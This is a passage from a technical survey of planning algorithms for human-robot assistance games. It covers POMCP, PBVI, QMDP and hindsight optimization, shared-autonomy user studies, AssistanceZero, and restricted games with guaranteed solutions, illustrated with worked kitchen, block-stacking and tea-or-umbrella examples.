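Silver and Veness prove that the estimated values converge to the optimal values, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h) / N(h)$. The proof treats each history as a state of an ordinary MDP. Drawing a hidden state from the belief and simulating forward produces histories with the same probabilities as in that MDP, so an existing convergence proof for tree search applies. The theorem assumes that the belief at the root is exact, the game has a fixed number of steps, and $c$ is chosen suitably.

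This guarantee applies only in the limit. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents another planner for robots, notes that POMCP can be slow when the reward comes only at the end, because few simulations reach it. The cooking task has this kind of reward. Suppose the goal is soup with one meat, one bread and two tomatoes, and both players act at random for two steps. With three ingredients to choose from, they make the soup in 12 of 256 equally likely sequences, or 4.7%. With six, they make it in 12 of 2,401, or 0.5%.

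### Adding the human's values to the tree

Zhang and colleagues applied POMCP directly to the coordinator's problem, with decision rules as the actions. POMCP's convergence theorem still applies because this problem is an ordinary POMDP. But the search tree has a branch for every combination of the agents' rules. In Zhang and colleagues' small test, two agents defended a computer network. Each agent had two actions and four possible private memories, which already gave 256 combinations.

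Malik and colleagues avoid these branches by storing an extra average at each node for every combination of goal and human action. In each simulation, their planner draws a goal along with the world state. The robot picks its action as in POMCP, using averages over all the goals because it doesn't know the true one. The simulated human picks an action using the averages for the drawn goal, plus a bonus for exploration.

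With six ingredients and two recipes, each player has seven actions. The coordinator has 343 actions at the first step, and its tree has about 218,000 branches by the second. The adapted tree has seven robot actions at the first step and 343 branches by the robot's second action.

Malik and colleagues state in their Theorem 4 that, with suitable exploration, the adapted planner also converges to the optimal value. They argue that the planner tries every human action infinitely often, so the human's averages converge to the true values. They conclude that the human's behavior is then fixed and that Silver and Veness's theorem applies.

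This argument has a gap, again found in a check original to this report. The true value of a human action depends on how the robot replies, and the robot's best reply depends on which humans take that action. More than one combination of human and robot behavior can therefore be consistent. Suppose the simulated robot in the kitchen cooks soup after either ingredient. Both kinds of human then prefer bread. They still try tomato occasionally, but mostly when they want soup, because that goal is more common and they lose only 0.5 by choosing tomato, instead of 1. Soup therefore remains the best reply to tomato, and the search can stay at 3.4 even though it keeps trying every action.

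Planning over decision rules avoids this problem. The rule "tomato for soup, bread for a sandwich" has its own branch, where the robot's replies are based only on simulations that follow that rule.

### The measurements from 2018

Malik and colleagues compared their adapted POMCP with the standard version on the cooking task. They also tested FV-POMCP, from *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014), a planner for teams whose members can see each other's actions. It handles large numbers of joint actions by splitting the team's value into parts.

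With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the average values were:

| Planner | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

The ranges overlap, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The difference was clearer when the number of recipes was fixed at two and the number of ingredients increased. Standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients, and FV-POMCP's results varied widely. With six and seven ingredients, only the adapted planner solved the game within 30,000 simulations. It also converged fastest when all three planners had 500,000 simulations on the six-ingredient game.

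One of the solved games had about $10^{10}$ states. The state count matters less for a planner like this than for PBVI, because the planner stores only the histories that its simulations reach.

A second test used a version of RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover collects rocks on Mars. The human and the rover take turns steering, and only the human knows what each type of rock is worth. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, both other planners used up the computer's 16 GB of memory almost immediately. The adapted planner found the optimal policy within two hours when each player took up to two steps.

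The PBVI experiment allowed one hour of computation on the cooking task. With three or four ingredients, the standard and adapted versions of PBVI both reached the maximum value of 0.9025. The standard version scored 0 with five ingredients, while the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven.

When Malik and colleagues instead increased the number of recipes to four, the adapted version scored about 0.68 and the standard one 0.45. The adapted version may have been limited by having too few beliefs or by a shared continuation, but the experiment doesn't show which.

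### Combining the update with other solvers

In an assistance game, the robot sees the world state but not the goal. This mixed observability lets a planner keep a separate set of vectors for each world state, even with the modified update. With 100 world states and 10 goals, each vector then has 10 entries instead of 1,000. However, the human's response still links the continuations.

Malik and colleagues expect their update to also work with SARSOP, a descendant of PBVI, and DESPOT, a descendant of POMCP. SARSOP uses upper and lower bounds on the value to focus on beliefs that the agent would reach under nearly optimal policies. In an assistance game, an easy upper bound is the value if the robot knew the goal, which is 5 in the kitchen example. SARSOP's backup would have to choose the continuations jointly, as in PBVI.

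DESPOT draws a fixed number of random scenarios before it searches and builds only the branches that occur in them. In an assistance game, each scenario could include a goal, and the simulated human could act on the current value estimates for that goal. As the estimates improved, the human's actions in a scenario might change, so the planner would have to update the branches. Like the adapted POMCP, the planner would also need a way to avoid settling on a poor convention.

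### Current limits of POMDP planners

Pineau and colleagues put the limit for exact planning at a few dozen states, and used PBVI to solve problems with about 1,000 states. Silver and Veness compared POMCP with SARSOP on the original, single-agent RockSample. They gave POMCP one second of computing time per action and SARSOP about 1,000 seconds in advance.

| States | SARSOP | POMCP | Random simulations without a tree |
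|---|---|---|---|
| 12,544 | 21.39 | 20.71 | 9.46 |
| 247,808 | 21.56 | 20.01 | 8.70 |
| 7,372,800 | Too large | 15.32 | 7.56 |

With four seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle problem. It also played a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, in which the player can't see the whole maze. It scored 260 on average, compared with 130 for random simulations without a tree. But the player had only four actions.

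Graphics processors have since made this kind of search much faster. The planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel. Earlier parallel planners lost time because their simulations had to wait for each other to update shared statistics. The new planner instead draws each action at random, favoring those that look best so far, and updates the statistics for all the simulations together. On three test problems, it was at least 20 times as efficient as the best earlier parallel planner.

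Even with more simulations, sampling planners can struggle when beliefs have many dimensions, which *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) still describes as a serious challenge. In its example, a robot is uncertain about its own position and about every landmark around it, so each new landmark adds dimensions to the belief.

Assistance games with many goals have a similar problem, because the adapted POMCP needs enough simulations of each goal to estimate the human's values. With four recipes, 30,000 simulations provide about 7,500 per goal. With $10^{400}$ possible houses, the planner would almost never draw the same goal twice, and hardly any of the houses it drew would match what the human had already built.

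### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues handle this many goals by replacing the samples with a neural network. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining tree search with a network. The AssistanceZero network uses the history so far to predict promising actions for the assistant, the value of the situation, the human's next action and the goal.

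The network represents the goal as the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for every possible house. These are enough to calculate the expected reward. A correct change to a block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p - 1$.

POMCP keeps the same goal throughout a simulation. AssistanceZero instead updates its predictions after every simulated step and averages the reward over the goals consistent with those predictions. During training, its network learns to imitate the search's choices, and the search then uses the improved network.

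Because the human follows a fixed model, the assistant only has to look for a best response to that model, not the joint optimum over both players' continuations. The method has no guarantee like those for PBVI and POMCP.

The Minecraft game has more than 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small share are valid at any moment, and an episode can last 1,500 steps. In tests with a simulated human that imitated recorded players, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't plan ahead, built 7% and reduced the human's count to 191. AssistanceZero did just as well when it used only its trained network, without search, during the test.

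Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people, using an assistant trained with a human model that combined imitation and planning. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

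## Fast approximations and the information they do not seek

A robot arm that helps someone eat has to choose a new motion many times a second, and a desktop assistant has to respond to every click. Planning over beliefs is usually too slow for this, so many working assistants use approximations that plan as if the uncertainty about the goal were about to disappear. These approximations have saved people a lot of time in user studies, but they give the assistant no reason to find out what the person wants.

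### QMDP

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling described QMDP in 1995. In an assistance problem it needs a fixed human model, and it begins by solving the problem for each goal separately, as if the robot knew that goal. Let $Q_\theta(s, a^R)$ be the value of taking action $a^R$ in state $s$ and then helping as well as possible with goal $\theta$. QMDP averages these values over the robot's belief,

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s, b, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R),$$

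and the robot takes the action with the highest average.

This takes little computation. With 1,000 world states and ten goals, a planner solves ten ordinary MDPs of 1,000 states each before the robot starts work. After that, calculating an action's value takes ten multiplications and a sum.

The robot has to find one action that suits all the goals, but only for the current step. Each $Q_\theta$ is calculated using the best later actions for its own goal, which the robot could carry out only if it learned the goal before its next move.

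Suppose the human in the soup-or-sandwich game always prepares bread, so the probability of soup is still 0.6 when the robot's turn comes. Suppose the robot can also wait, which reduces the reward by 0.1, or ask the human, which reduces it by 0.5 and reveals the goal. It can act again after either. The table leaves out the reward for the bread, and its last column shows the reward the robot can actually expect if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

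| Robot's action | Value if it knew the goal was soup | Value if it knew the goal was a sandwich | QMDP value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook soup | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Cook a sandwich | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wait | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Ask | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With QMDP, the robot waits. The human has nothing left to do, so the probability of soup stays at 0.6 and the same calculation makes the robot wait again. If it has ten actions in total, it waits nine times and then cooks soup, for an average of $2.4 - 0.9 = 1.5$, which is less than the 2.4 it would average by cooking soup immediately. A planner that tracks the belief asks the human and earns 3.5.

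Asking is the best action whenever the probability of soup is between 0.125 and 0.875, but a QMDP robot never asks. It waits if the probability is between 0.025 and 0.975 and cooks otherwise.

A question is useless to a robot that already knows the goal. In each of the separate MDPs, asking therefore has a lower value than any way of passing the time with a smaller penalty, and this remains true after averaging over the goals. If the robot couldn't wait, QMDP would choose to ask, since 3.5 is more than 2.4. But it would give wiping the counter the same value if that also had a penalty of 0.5, because it assumes that the robot will know the goal after any action.

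QMDP's values are also too optimistic in general. Write $V^{\pi}_\theta(s)$ for the value of robot policy $\pi$ when the goal is $\theta$. Then

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, V^{\pi}_\theta(s) \;\le\; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_\theta(s).$$

The left side uses a single policy for all goals, while the right side uses a separate policy for each goal, as if the robot could choose with hindsight. This is why QMDP is also called hindsight optimization. In the kitchen example, the left side is 3.5 and the right side is 4.

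### Rollouts and lookahead

Solving an MDP for every goal can itself take too long. Fern and colleagues therefore also used the rollouts mentioned earlier, in which the human finishes the task alone after one action by the assistant. If the assistant's own reward is included, the value of an action is

$$H_r(s, b, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \Big[ R(s, a^R; \theta) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^R)\, \bar{V}^H(s', \theta) \Big],$$

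where $\bar{V}^H(s', \theta)$ is the human's average total over the simulations that start in $s'$.

Rollouts also give no value to information, because in a rollout the robot never acts again and so could not use what it learned. QMDP instead assumes that the robot will get the information whatever it does. The human in the kitchen example can't cook, so waiting has a rollout value of −0.1 and asking has −0.5. The robot therefore cooks soup straight away and earns 2.4 on average.

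This difference may explain why, in Fern and colleagues' own kitchen game, the assistant with rollouts helped earlier than the one without. Their myopic policy for helper-action MDPs also does not account for the value of information, but the entropy bound on regret described earlier still applies to it.

A planner can correct some of this shortsightedness by searching a few steps ahead. Fern and colleagues use sparse sampling, which draws a goal from the belief, simulates the human's response, updates the belief, and applies one of the fast formulas at the end of each branch. They did not include questions in their experiments, but expected a small amount of lookahead to be enough to handle them.

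In the kitchen, the amount of lookahead the robot needs depends on the formula used at the end of the branch. With QMDP, one step of lookahead lowers the value of waiting from 3.9 to 3.8, and each further step lowers it by another 0.1, so the robot needs five steps before it prefers to ask. With rollout values, one step is enough, because waiting is then worth $2.4 - 0.1 = 2.3$ and asking is worth $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$.

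### Hindsight optimization for shared control

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a device such as a joystick while software adds movements of its own. These systems commonly predict the person's goal first and help only once confidence in the prediction is high enough. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead used QMDP to help with all the likely goals at once.

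Suppose a robot hand is near two objects, and the person is equally likely to want either. If the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the robot holds back until the person's inputs favor one. If both objects are in front of the hand, moving forward helps with both, so the robot can do that before the inputs favor either.

At each moment the robot sees the person's input $u$ and then chooses the movement $a$ with the lowest expected cost,

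$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, u, a),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is now the cost of reaching the goal instead of a reward. To calculate it, the robot assumes that the person will stop steering and that it will finish the task alone. This is the reverse of Fern and colleagues' rollouts, in which the human finishes alone. It has the advantage that errors in the model of the person's future inputs can't affect the cost estimates, though the robot still needs a model of the person to infer the goal.

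The cost per time step is constant while the hand is far from the goal and falls as the hand gets close. The arm therefore moves steadily at first and helps less near the object, where the person may want to adjust the grip. Because this cost has an exact formula, the system can update its belief and its movement 50 times a second.

The belief depends only on the joystick inputs, not on how the arm moves. Otherwise the robot would treat its own movement towards a likely object as evidence that the person wanted that object, and would grow more confident in its first guess.

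### Three user studies

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell tested hindsight optimization with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimization and once with a method that blended in more help as the robot's hand approached an object. People were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. But they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

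*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added two larger studies. In the first, 22 people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. Their joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, hindsight optimization, and full automation, in which the robot chose the bite.

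The blending method gave no help 69% of the time, because it couldn't tell which bite the person wanted. It took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping, while the whole movement took 18.5 seconds with hindsight optimization. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which every bite required, and hindsight optimization helped with this from the start. It also had a significantly higher success rate than blending or steering without help, and participants ranked it above blending.

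The automatic robot was faster still, but some people disliked having no choice of bite. With hindsight optimization, when the camera had misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

In the other study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, so the two had to stay out of each other's way. One version of the robot followed a fixed order. Another predicted the person's next box, committed to a different box once it was 50% confident, and stuck with that choice. The third used hindsight optimization and kept adjusting.

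| Robot's method | Average total time | Trials with a collision, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 58.6 seconds | 12 |
| Predict, then act | 60.6 seconds | 8 |
| Hindsight optimization | 65.9 seconds | 0 |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. The adaptive robot avoided all collisions but moved more slowly than the other two, partly because they could use a better motion planner.

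These studies are good evidence that a robot should help before the goal is clear. They don't show whether it should also try to find out the goal, because none of the methods did that.

### When the human reveals the goal anyway

The main defense of QMDP is that an assistant gets information without seeking it. Fern and colleagues argue that people's first few actions often reveal their goal, even if the assistant does nothing. Javdani and colleagues add that a person using a joystick constantly provides new evidence. They also cite research on robots that manipulate objects by touch, in which QMDP did about as well as methods that gather information deliberately.

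The kitchen example can show how much free information is enough. Suppose the human keeps working, and that each time the robot waits, there is a probability $q$ that the human's next action reveals the goal. The robot has to wait $1/q$ times on average, so waiting until the goal is clear is worth

$$4 - \frac{0.1}{q}.$$

When $q$ is above 0.2, this is more than the 3.5 from asking. The QMDP robot is right to wait if people usually reveal their goal within five steps, but should ask if they take longer.

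A further advantage of shared control is that the person's input is informative when the robot needs the information. The person and the robot move the same arm and the robot uses the person's cost function, so if the robot's best movement depends on the goal, the person's does too. For the gift-wrapping task, Javdani and colleagues used a model in which the robot's movements couldn't affect what the person revealed, so a planner that valued information could not have obtained more of it.

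The kitchen lacks this advantage because the two players have different jobs. If the human ignores the robot, bread is their best ingredient for both meals, while the robot's best action depends entirely on the meal. The defense also fails if the person stops giving input, because the shared-control robot then moves to the position with the lowest expected cost and stays there with its belief unchanged.

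Javdani and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. To gather information in shared control, a robot might have to move the arm where the person's next input would best distinguish the goals, even if the person didn't want to go there. Such frustration is a good reason to give questions a large penalty. In the kitchen, a planner that takes the belief into account would stop asking if the penalty for a question exceeded 1.6, the difference between the 4 for the right meal and the 2.4 for cooking soup. QMDP would never ask, even if the penalty for a question were only slightly larger than the penalty for waiting.

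The other argument for the shortcuts is that they save computing time. In Fern and colleagues' tests, deeper searches gave small improvements at best and took many times longer. But their assistants could not ask questions, so the tests left out the actions for which lookahead matters most.

### Planners that gather information on purpose

In 2012, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez presented POMCoP, a belief-space planner for computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative games. The sidekick has to infer what the human player is trying to do while helping them do it. Macindoe's doctoral thesis describes planners that account for how the sidekick's actions will change its own beliefs, including those about the player's intentions. These planners add actions for gathering information and communicating to earlier models of assistance, and use Monte Carlo tree search to choose among them.

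Tree search of this kind would solve the wait-or-ask problem. In its simulations, histories that begin with a question split into two branches, one for each answer, and the robot learns to cook the right meal in each. Histories that begin with waiting do not split, so the robot has to choose one meal for both goals. The search finds that asking is better without a special rule about questions.

A robot can also learn from how people react to its movements. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) planned an autonomous car's movements by predicting how other drivers would respond, and used the responses to infer the drivers' internal state. For example, a car could edge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there is willing to make room.

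Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, made a person's willingness to adapt part of the hidden state. In their task, someone uses a joystick to clear bottles from a table. The person heads for the left bottle, but the robot knows that the right one is a better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot has to infer which bottle the person is aiming for and the person's adaptability $\alpha$, which is the probability of switching to the robot's goal:

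$$P(g' \mid \alpha, g^H, g^R) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } g' = g^R \\ 1 - \alpha & \text{if } g' = g^H, \end{cases}$$

where $g^H$ is the person's current goal, $g^R$ is the goal that the person thinks the robot has, and $g'$ is the person's next goal. The formula applies when the two goals differ. The person judges the robot's goal from its last few movements only.

The robot learns nothing about $\alpha$ if it follows the person to the left bottle, because the two already agree. Suppose $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the robot moves clearly towards the right bottle. If it could see the person switch, the probability that $\alpha$ is 0.9 would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In practice it has to infer the switch from noisy joystick inputs, so it learns more slowly.

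The test can reduce the robot's reward, because Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever the robot appears to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. These penalties add up with a stubborn person, and the robot gives in to keep the person's trust, but it can insist on the better bottle if the person is adaptable. A planner that treats the person's adaptability $\alpha$ as hidden can weigh the penalty for a short disagreement against what it would learn. QMDP assumes that $\alpha$ will be known after the next step anyway, so it assigns no value to learning it through disagreement.

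In an experiment with 51 people, teams with this robot did significantly better than teams in which the robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot remained high. Unlike in an assistance game, the robot in this model knows which goal is better and tries to change the person's mind. If it were wrong about the bottles, it would steer people towards a worse choice.

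### Learning the belief and the policy together

Recent systems often train the assistant's behavior instead of calculating it from a formula. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, introduced BRACE, which decides how strongly to mix a person's input $h$ with an expert program's action $w$:

$$a = (1 - \gamma)\, h + \gamma\, w.$$

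A neural network chooses $\gamma$ from the current state, the nearby obstacles and the probabilities of all the goals. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities, using a model in which people mostly steer towards their goal. Reinforcement learning trains the network and also adjusts the goal model's parameters. A model that predicts goals well on its own may still be uncertain at the wrong moments, for instance in a narrow gap where the person needs help. When Farhadi and colleagues froze the goal model after its initial training, the success rate was 81.5%, compared with 94.9% when they kept training it with the policy.

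Twelve people used BRACE and four alternatives to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. One alternative, IDA, intervenes only when it estimates that the expert's action is better than the person's. Another, DQN, learns to assist without an explicit model of goals.

| Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 seconds |
| User sets $\gamma$ | 86.8% | 4.5 seconds |
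| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 seconds |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 seconds |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 seconds |

In a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, DQN 74% and IDA 68%.

BRACE typically began with $\gamma$ at about 0.28 and raised it to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best $\gamma$ falls as uncertainty grows, but they assume that extra help is more valuable for the true goal than for the average goal. If the same movement helps equally with every goal, uncertainty is no reason to give less help. In the feeding study, turning the fork was such a movement, and participants wanted help with it early.

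They also derive a formula for the benefit of using the full belief. With $U_\theta(\gamma)$ for the value of a mix when the goal is $\theta$, $\gamma^*_\theta$ for the best mix for that goal and $\gamma^*$ for the best mix given the belief, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_\theta(\gamma^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\gamma^*)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|U''_\theta(\tilde{\gamma})|\,(\gamma^*_\theta - \gamma^*)^2\big],$$

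where $\tilde{\gamma}$ lies between the two mixes. Farhadi and colleagues present this as the advantage over a system that commits to the most likely goal. But only a robot that knew the true goal could always choose $\gamma^*_\theta$, so the formula really measures how much the robot would gain by learning the goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, their best mixes are 0.3 and 0.9, and the curvature $|U''_\theta|$ is 10. The best compromise is 0.6, and knowing the goal would be worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10 \cdot 0.3^2 = 0.45$. A robot that could ask should do so if the question cost less than that.

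BRACE has no such option because it can only adjust $\gamma$. But its screen shows the person which goal it estimates is most likely and how much it is helping, so people can notice a wrong guess and steer against it. This gives the system some of the benefit of asking a question without interrupting them.

AssistanceZero, the 2025 Minecraft assistant, updates its goal predictions after every simulated step of its search, so it can give credit to an action that leads the human to reveal more about the house they want to build.

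Other researchers have recently kept the QMDP shortcut and looked for problems where it is safe to use. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend it to two players by valuing each pair of actions as if the human and the robot would both know the goal from the next step on. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rarely accurate for typical POMDPs, but it is exact in games where the human's first action can reveal the goal completely.

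## Restricted games with fast guaranteed solutions

Two results from July 2026 give fast algorithms with proven guarantees, but each applies only to a restricted kind of assistance game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study games in which the human's first action can reveal the goal without losing reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a single exchange that the players repeat many times, and their algorithm guarantees only about 63% of the best value.

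### The two-shape example

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The human places the first block and the robot puts the second on top of it. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

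| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Consider first a literal robot, which expects the human to act as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put the next block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place the last two blocks in either order, so the robot treats their choice as a coin toss. If $b$ is the prior probability of the wide shape, its probability after a side block is

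$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

After the human adds a side block, the robot's best reply is another side block only if the probability of the wide shape is now above 1/2, which requires $b > 1/3$. If $b$ is 0.2, that probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot is certain that the goal is tall and adds a side block. A human who wants the wide shape gets the tall one either way, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible here.

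A more rational human would not help, since the calculation already assumes perfect rationality. In general, if all $k$ best actions for one goal are among the $m$ best actions for another, seeing one of the $k$ actions multiplies the odds of the first goal against the second by only $m/k$, which is 2 in the block example. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, had already proved that this kind of inference has an upper limit.

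### One more round of reasoning

The pragmatic robot instead expects a human who anticipates how a literal robot would reply. The calculation makes this imagined literal robot Boltzmann-rational, so it occasionally picks the worse reply. With $b = 0.2$ and a rationality parameter of 1, it replies to a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and to a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human can then expect these rewards:

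| Human's block | Goal is wide | Goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The human's best action is now side if the goal is wide and top if the goal is tall. The pragmatic robot expects this, so it knows the goal after one block and can complete the right shape for the full reward of 2.

The noise is essential when $b$ is below 1/3. If the imagined robot always chose its best reply, the human would earn 0 with either block when the goal is wide and 2 with either block when it is tall, so she would have no reason to prefer one. With a rationality parameter of 10, side is better than top by only 0.0025 when the goal is wide. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human's rationality must grow exponentially with the imagined robot's for the signal to stay clear. A designer can choose a moderate amount of noise, since the imagined robot exists only in the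 calculation, but real people would still have to reason roughly this way.

The example can also be solved without inferring the human's goal. The pragmatic robot adds a side block whatever the human does, and a robot that always did this would earn 2 under either goal. The modified backup would find that plan immediately, with the value vector $(2, 2)$. The literal robot fails because it acts on a bad guess about the goal.

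### The two conditions

Let $V^O(s; \theta)$ be the highest value the players can reach from state $s$ if both know the goal, and let $Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ be the value of a pair of actions followed by the best play with a known goal. Write $A^*(\theta)$ for the set of best actions for a human with goal $\theta$ who expects the noisy literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable at a state and belief if it meets two conditions, in the limit where the human and the imagined robot become perfectly rational:

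- **Disjoint action sets.** No action is in both $A^*(\theta)$ and $A^*(\theta')$ for two different goals.
- **Zero-cost signaling.** For every goal $\theta$ and every action $a^H$ in $A^*(\theta)$,
$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta).$$

The blocks meet both conditions because the tall shape can be built in either order. A human who wants the tall shape can place the top block first at no loss, so placing the side block first can signal the wide shape.

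The proof of optimality compares the pair with players who both know the goal. Such players could always imitate a pair in which only the human knows it, so their value, $V^O(s; \theta)$, is an upper bound for every goal. In an action-separable game, the human takes an action from $A^*(\theta)$, and the robot learns the goal from this action because the sets are disjoint. The action and the robot's best reply still allow the full value, and both players can then follow the best policy for the goal. They reach the upper bound for every goal, so their policies are jointly optimal.

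The two-player version of QMDP described earlier is therefore exact in these games, however long they last.

### The algorithm

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks the conditions and finds the signals at the same time. For a given state and belief, it works as follows:

1. For each goal, find the best actions for a human working alone.
2. For each human action, use Bayes' rule to calculate what the literal robot would believe.
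3. Calculate the probabilities of the noisy literal robot's replies.
4. Use them to calculate the value of every human action for every goal.
5. For each goal, collect the actions with the highest value. Stop and report failure if one of them already belongs to another goal.
6. Check that each of these actions, with the robot's best reply, reaches $V^O(s; \theta)$. Stop and report failure if it does not.
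7. Return the table of goals and their actions.

During play, the robot looks up the goal that matches the human's action and takes the best reply for that goal, so it never has to plan over beliefs.

The running time is $O(|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^R|)$. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, this is on the order of 1,000 operations, while the coordinator's POMDP has $10^{11}$ actions. This count excludes the work of computing the values for known goals, which the planner does by solving ordinary MDPs for each goal.

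### The kitchen is not action-separable

In the soup-or-sandwich game, the full-information value is 5 for either goal, with 1 for bread and 4 for the right meal. Preparing tomato to signal soup allows only 4.5, a loss of 0.5. Bread is the only ingredient that allows the full 5 under either goal, but it can't signal both.

The game fails the algorithm's zero-cost test even though the algorithm's solution is optimal. With a rationality parameter of 1 for the imagined robot, a human who wants soup expects 4.43 from tomato and 3.76 from bread, while a human who wants a sandwich expects 0.07 from tomato and 2.24 from bread. The first human should therefore choose tomato and the second bread, which is the joint optimum. The zero-cost test compares 4.5 with 5 and rejects the game. A failure report means that the algorithm can't guarantee its solution, but the solution may still be the best one.

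The game would be action-separable if tomato earned 1 instead of 0.5 when the goal is soup. Two ingredients would then be equally good for soup, and a literal robot would expect a human who wanted soup to choose either with equal probability. The human, anticipating the robot's replies, would always choose tomato, and the pair would earn 5 with either goal.

The conditions also require at least as many human actions as goals, because each goal needs an action of its own. This rules out tasks like building a Minecraft house, where no single action could identify one of $10^{400}$ designs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when an action suits several goals and so only narrows down which one the human has.

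### Choosing the robot's replies as a set

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let different goals share a signal and let signals reduce the reward, but their game restarts after each exchange. The human can best-respond to any table of robot replies, so the planner only has to choose the table.

Write $S$ for the table as a set of action-reply pairs, the representation introduced earlier. With non-negative rewards and a belief $b$ about the goal, the set is worth

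$$V(S) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{(a^H, a^R) \in S} R(a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

and the empty set is worth 0.

A set may contain at most one reply for each human action. This constraint is a partition matroid, which divides the items into groups and allows at most a fixed number from each, here one. In general, a matroid is a collection of allowed sets with two properties. Removing items from an allowed set leaves an allowed set, and if one allowed set is larger than another, the smaller set can gain an item from the larger and still be allowed.

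The diminishing returns mentioned earlier, or submodularity, have this exact form:

$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S) \le V(S' \cup \{x\}) - V(S') \quad \text{whenever } S' \subseteq S.$$

For a single goal, a new pair helps only if its reward beats the best one already in the set. A larger set has at least as high a best reward, so adding the same pair to it helps no more than adding it to the smaller set. This remains true when the rewards are averaged over goals.

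### A greedy choice that goes wrong

Suppose someone wants either tea (probability 0.55) or an umbrella (0.45), and can ring for the robot from the hall or the study. Tea is worth 1 in the hall and 0.9 in the study, where it arrives slightly cold. The umbrella is worth 1 in the hall and 0 in the study.

| Pair | Value alone | Value added after "hall: tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Hall: tea | 0.55 | Already chosen |
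| Study: tea | 0.495 | 0 |
| Hall: umbrella | 0.45 | Not allowed |
| Study: umbrella | 0 | 0 |

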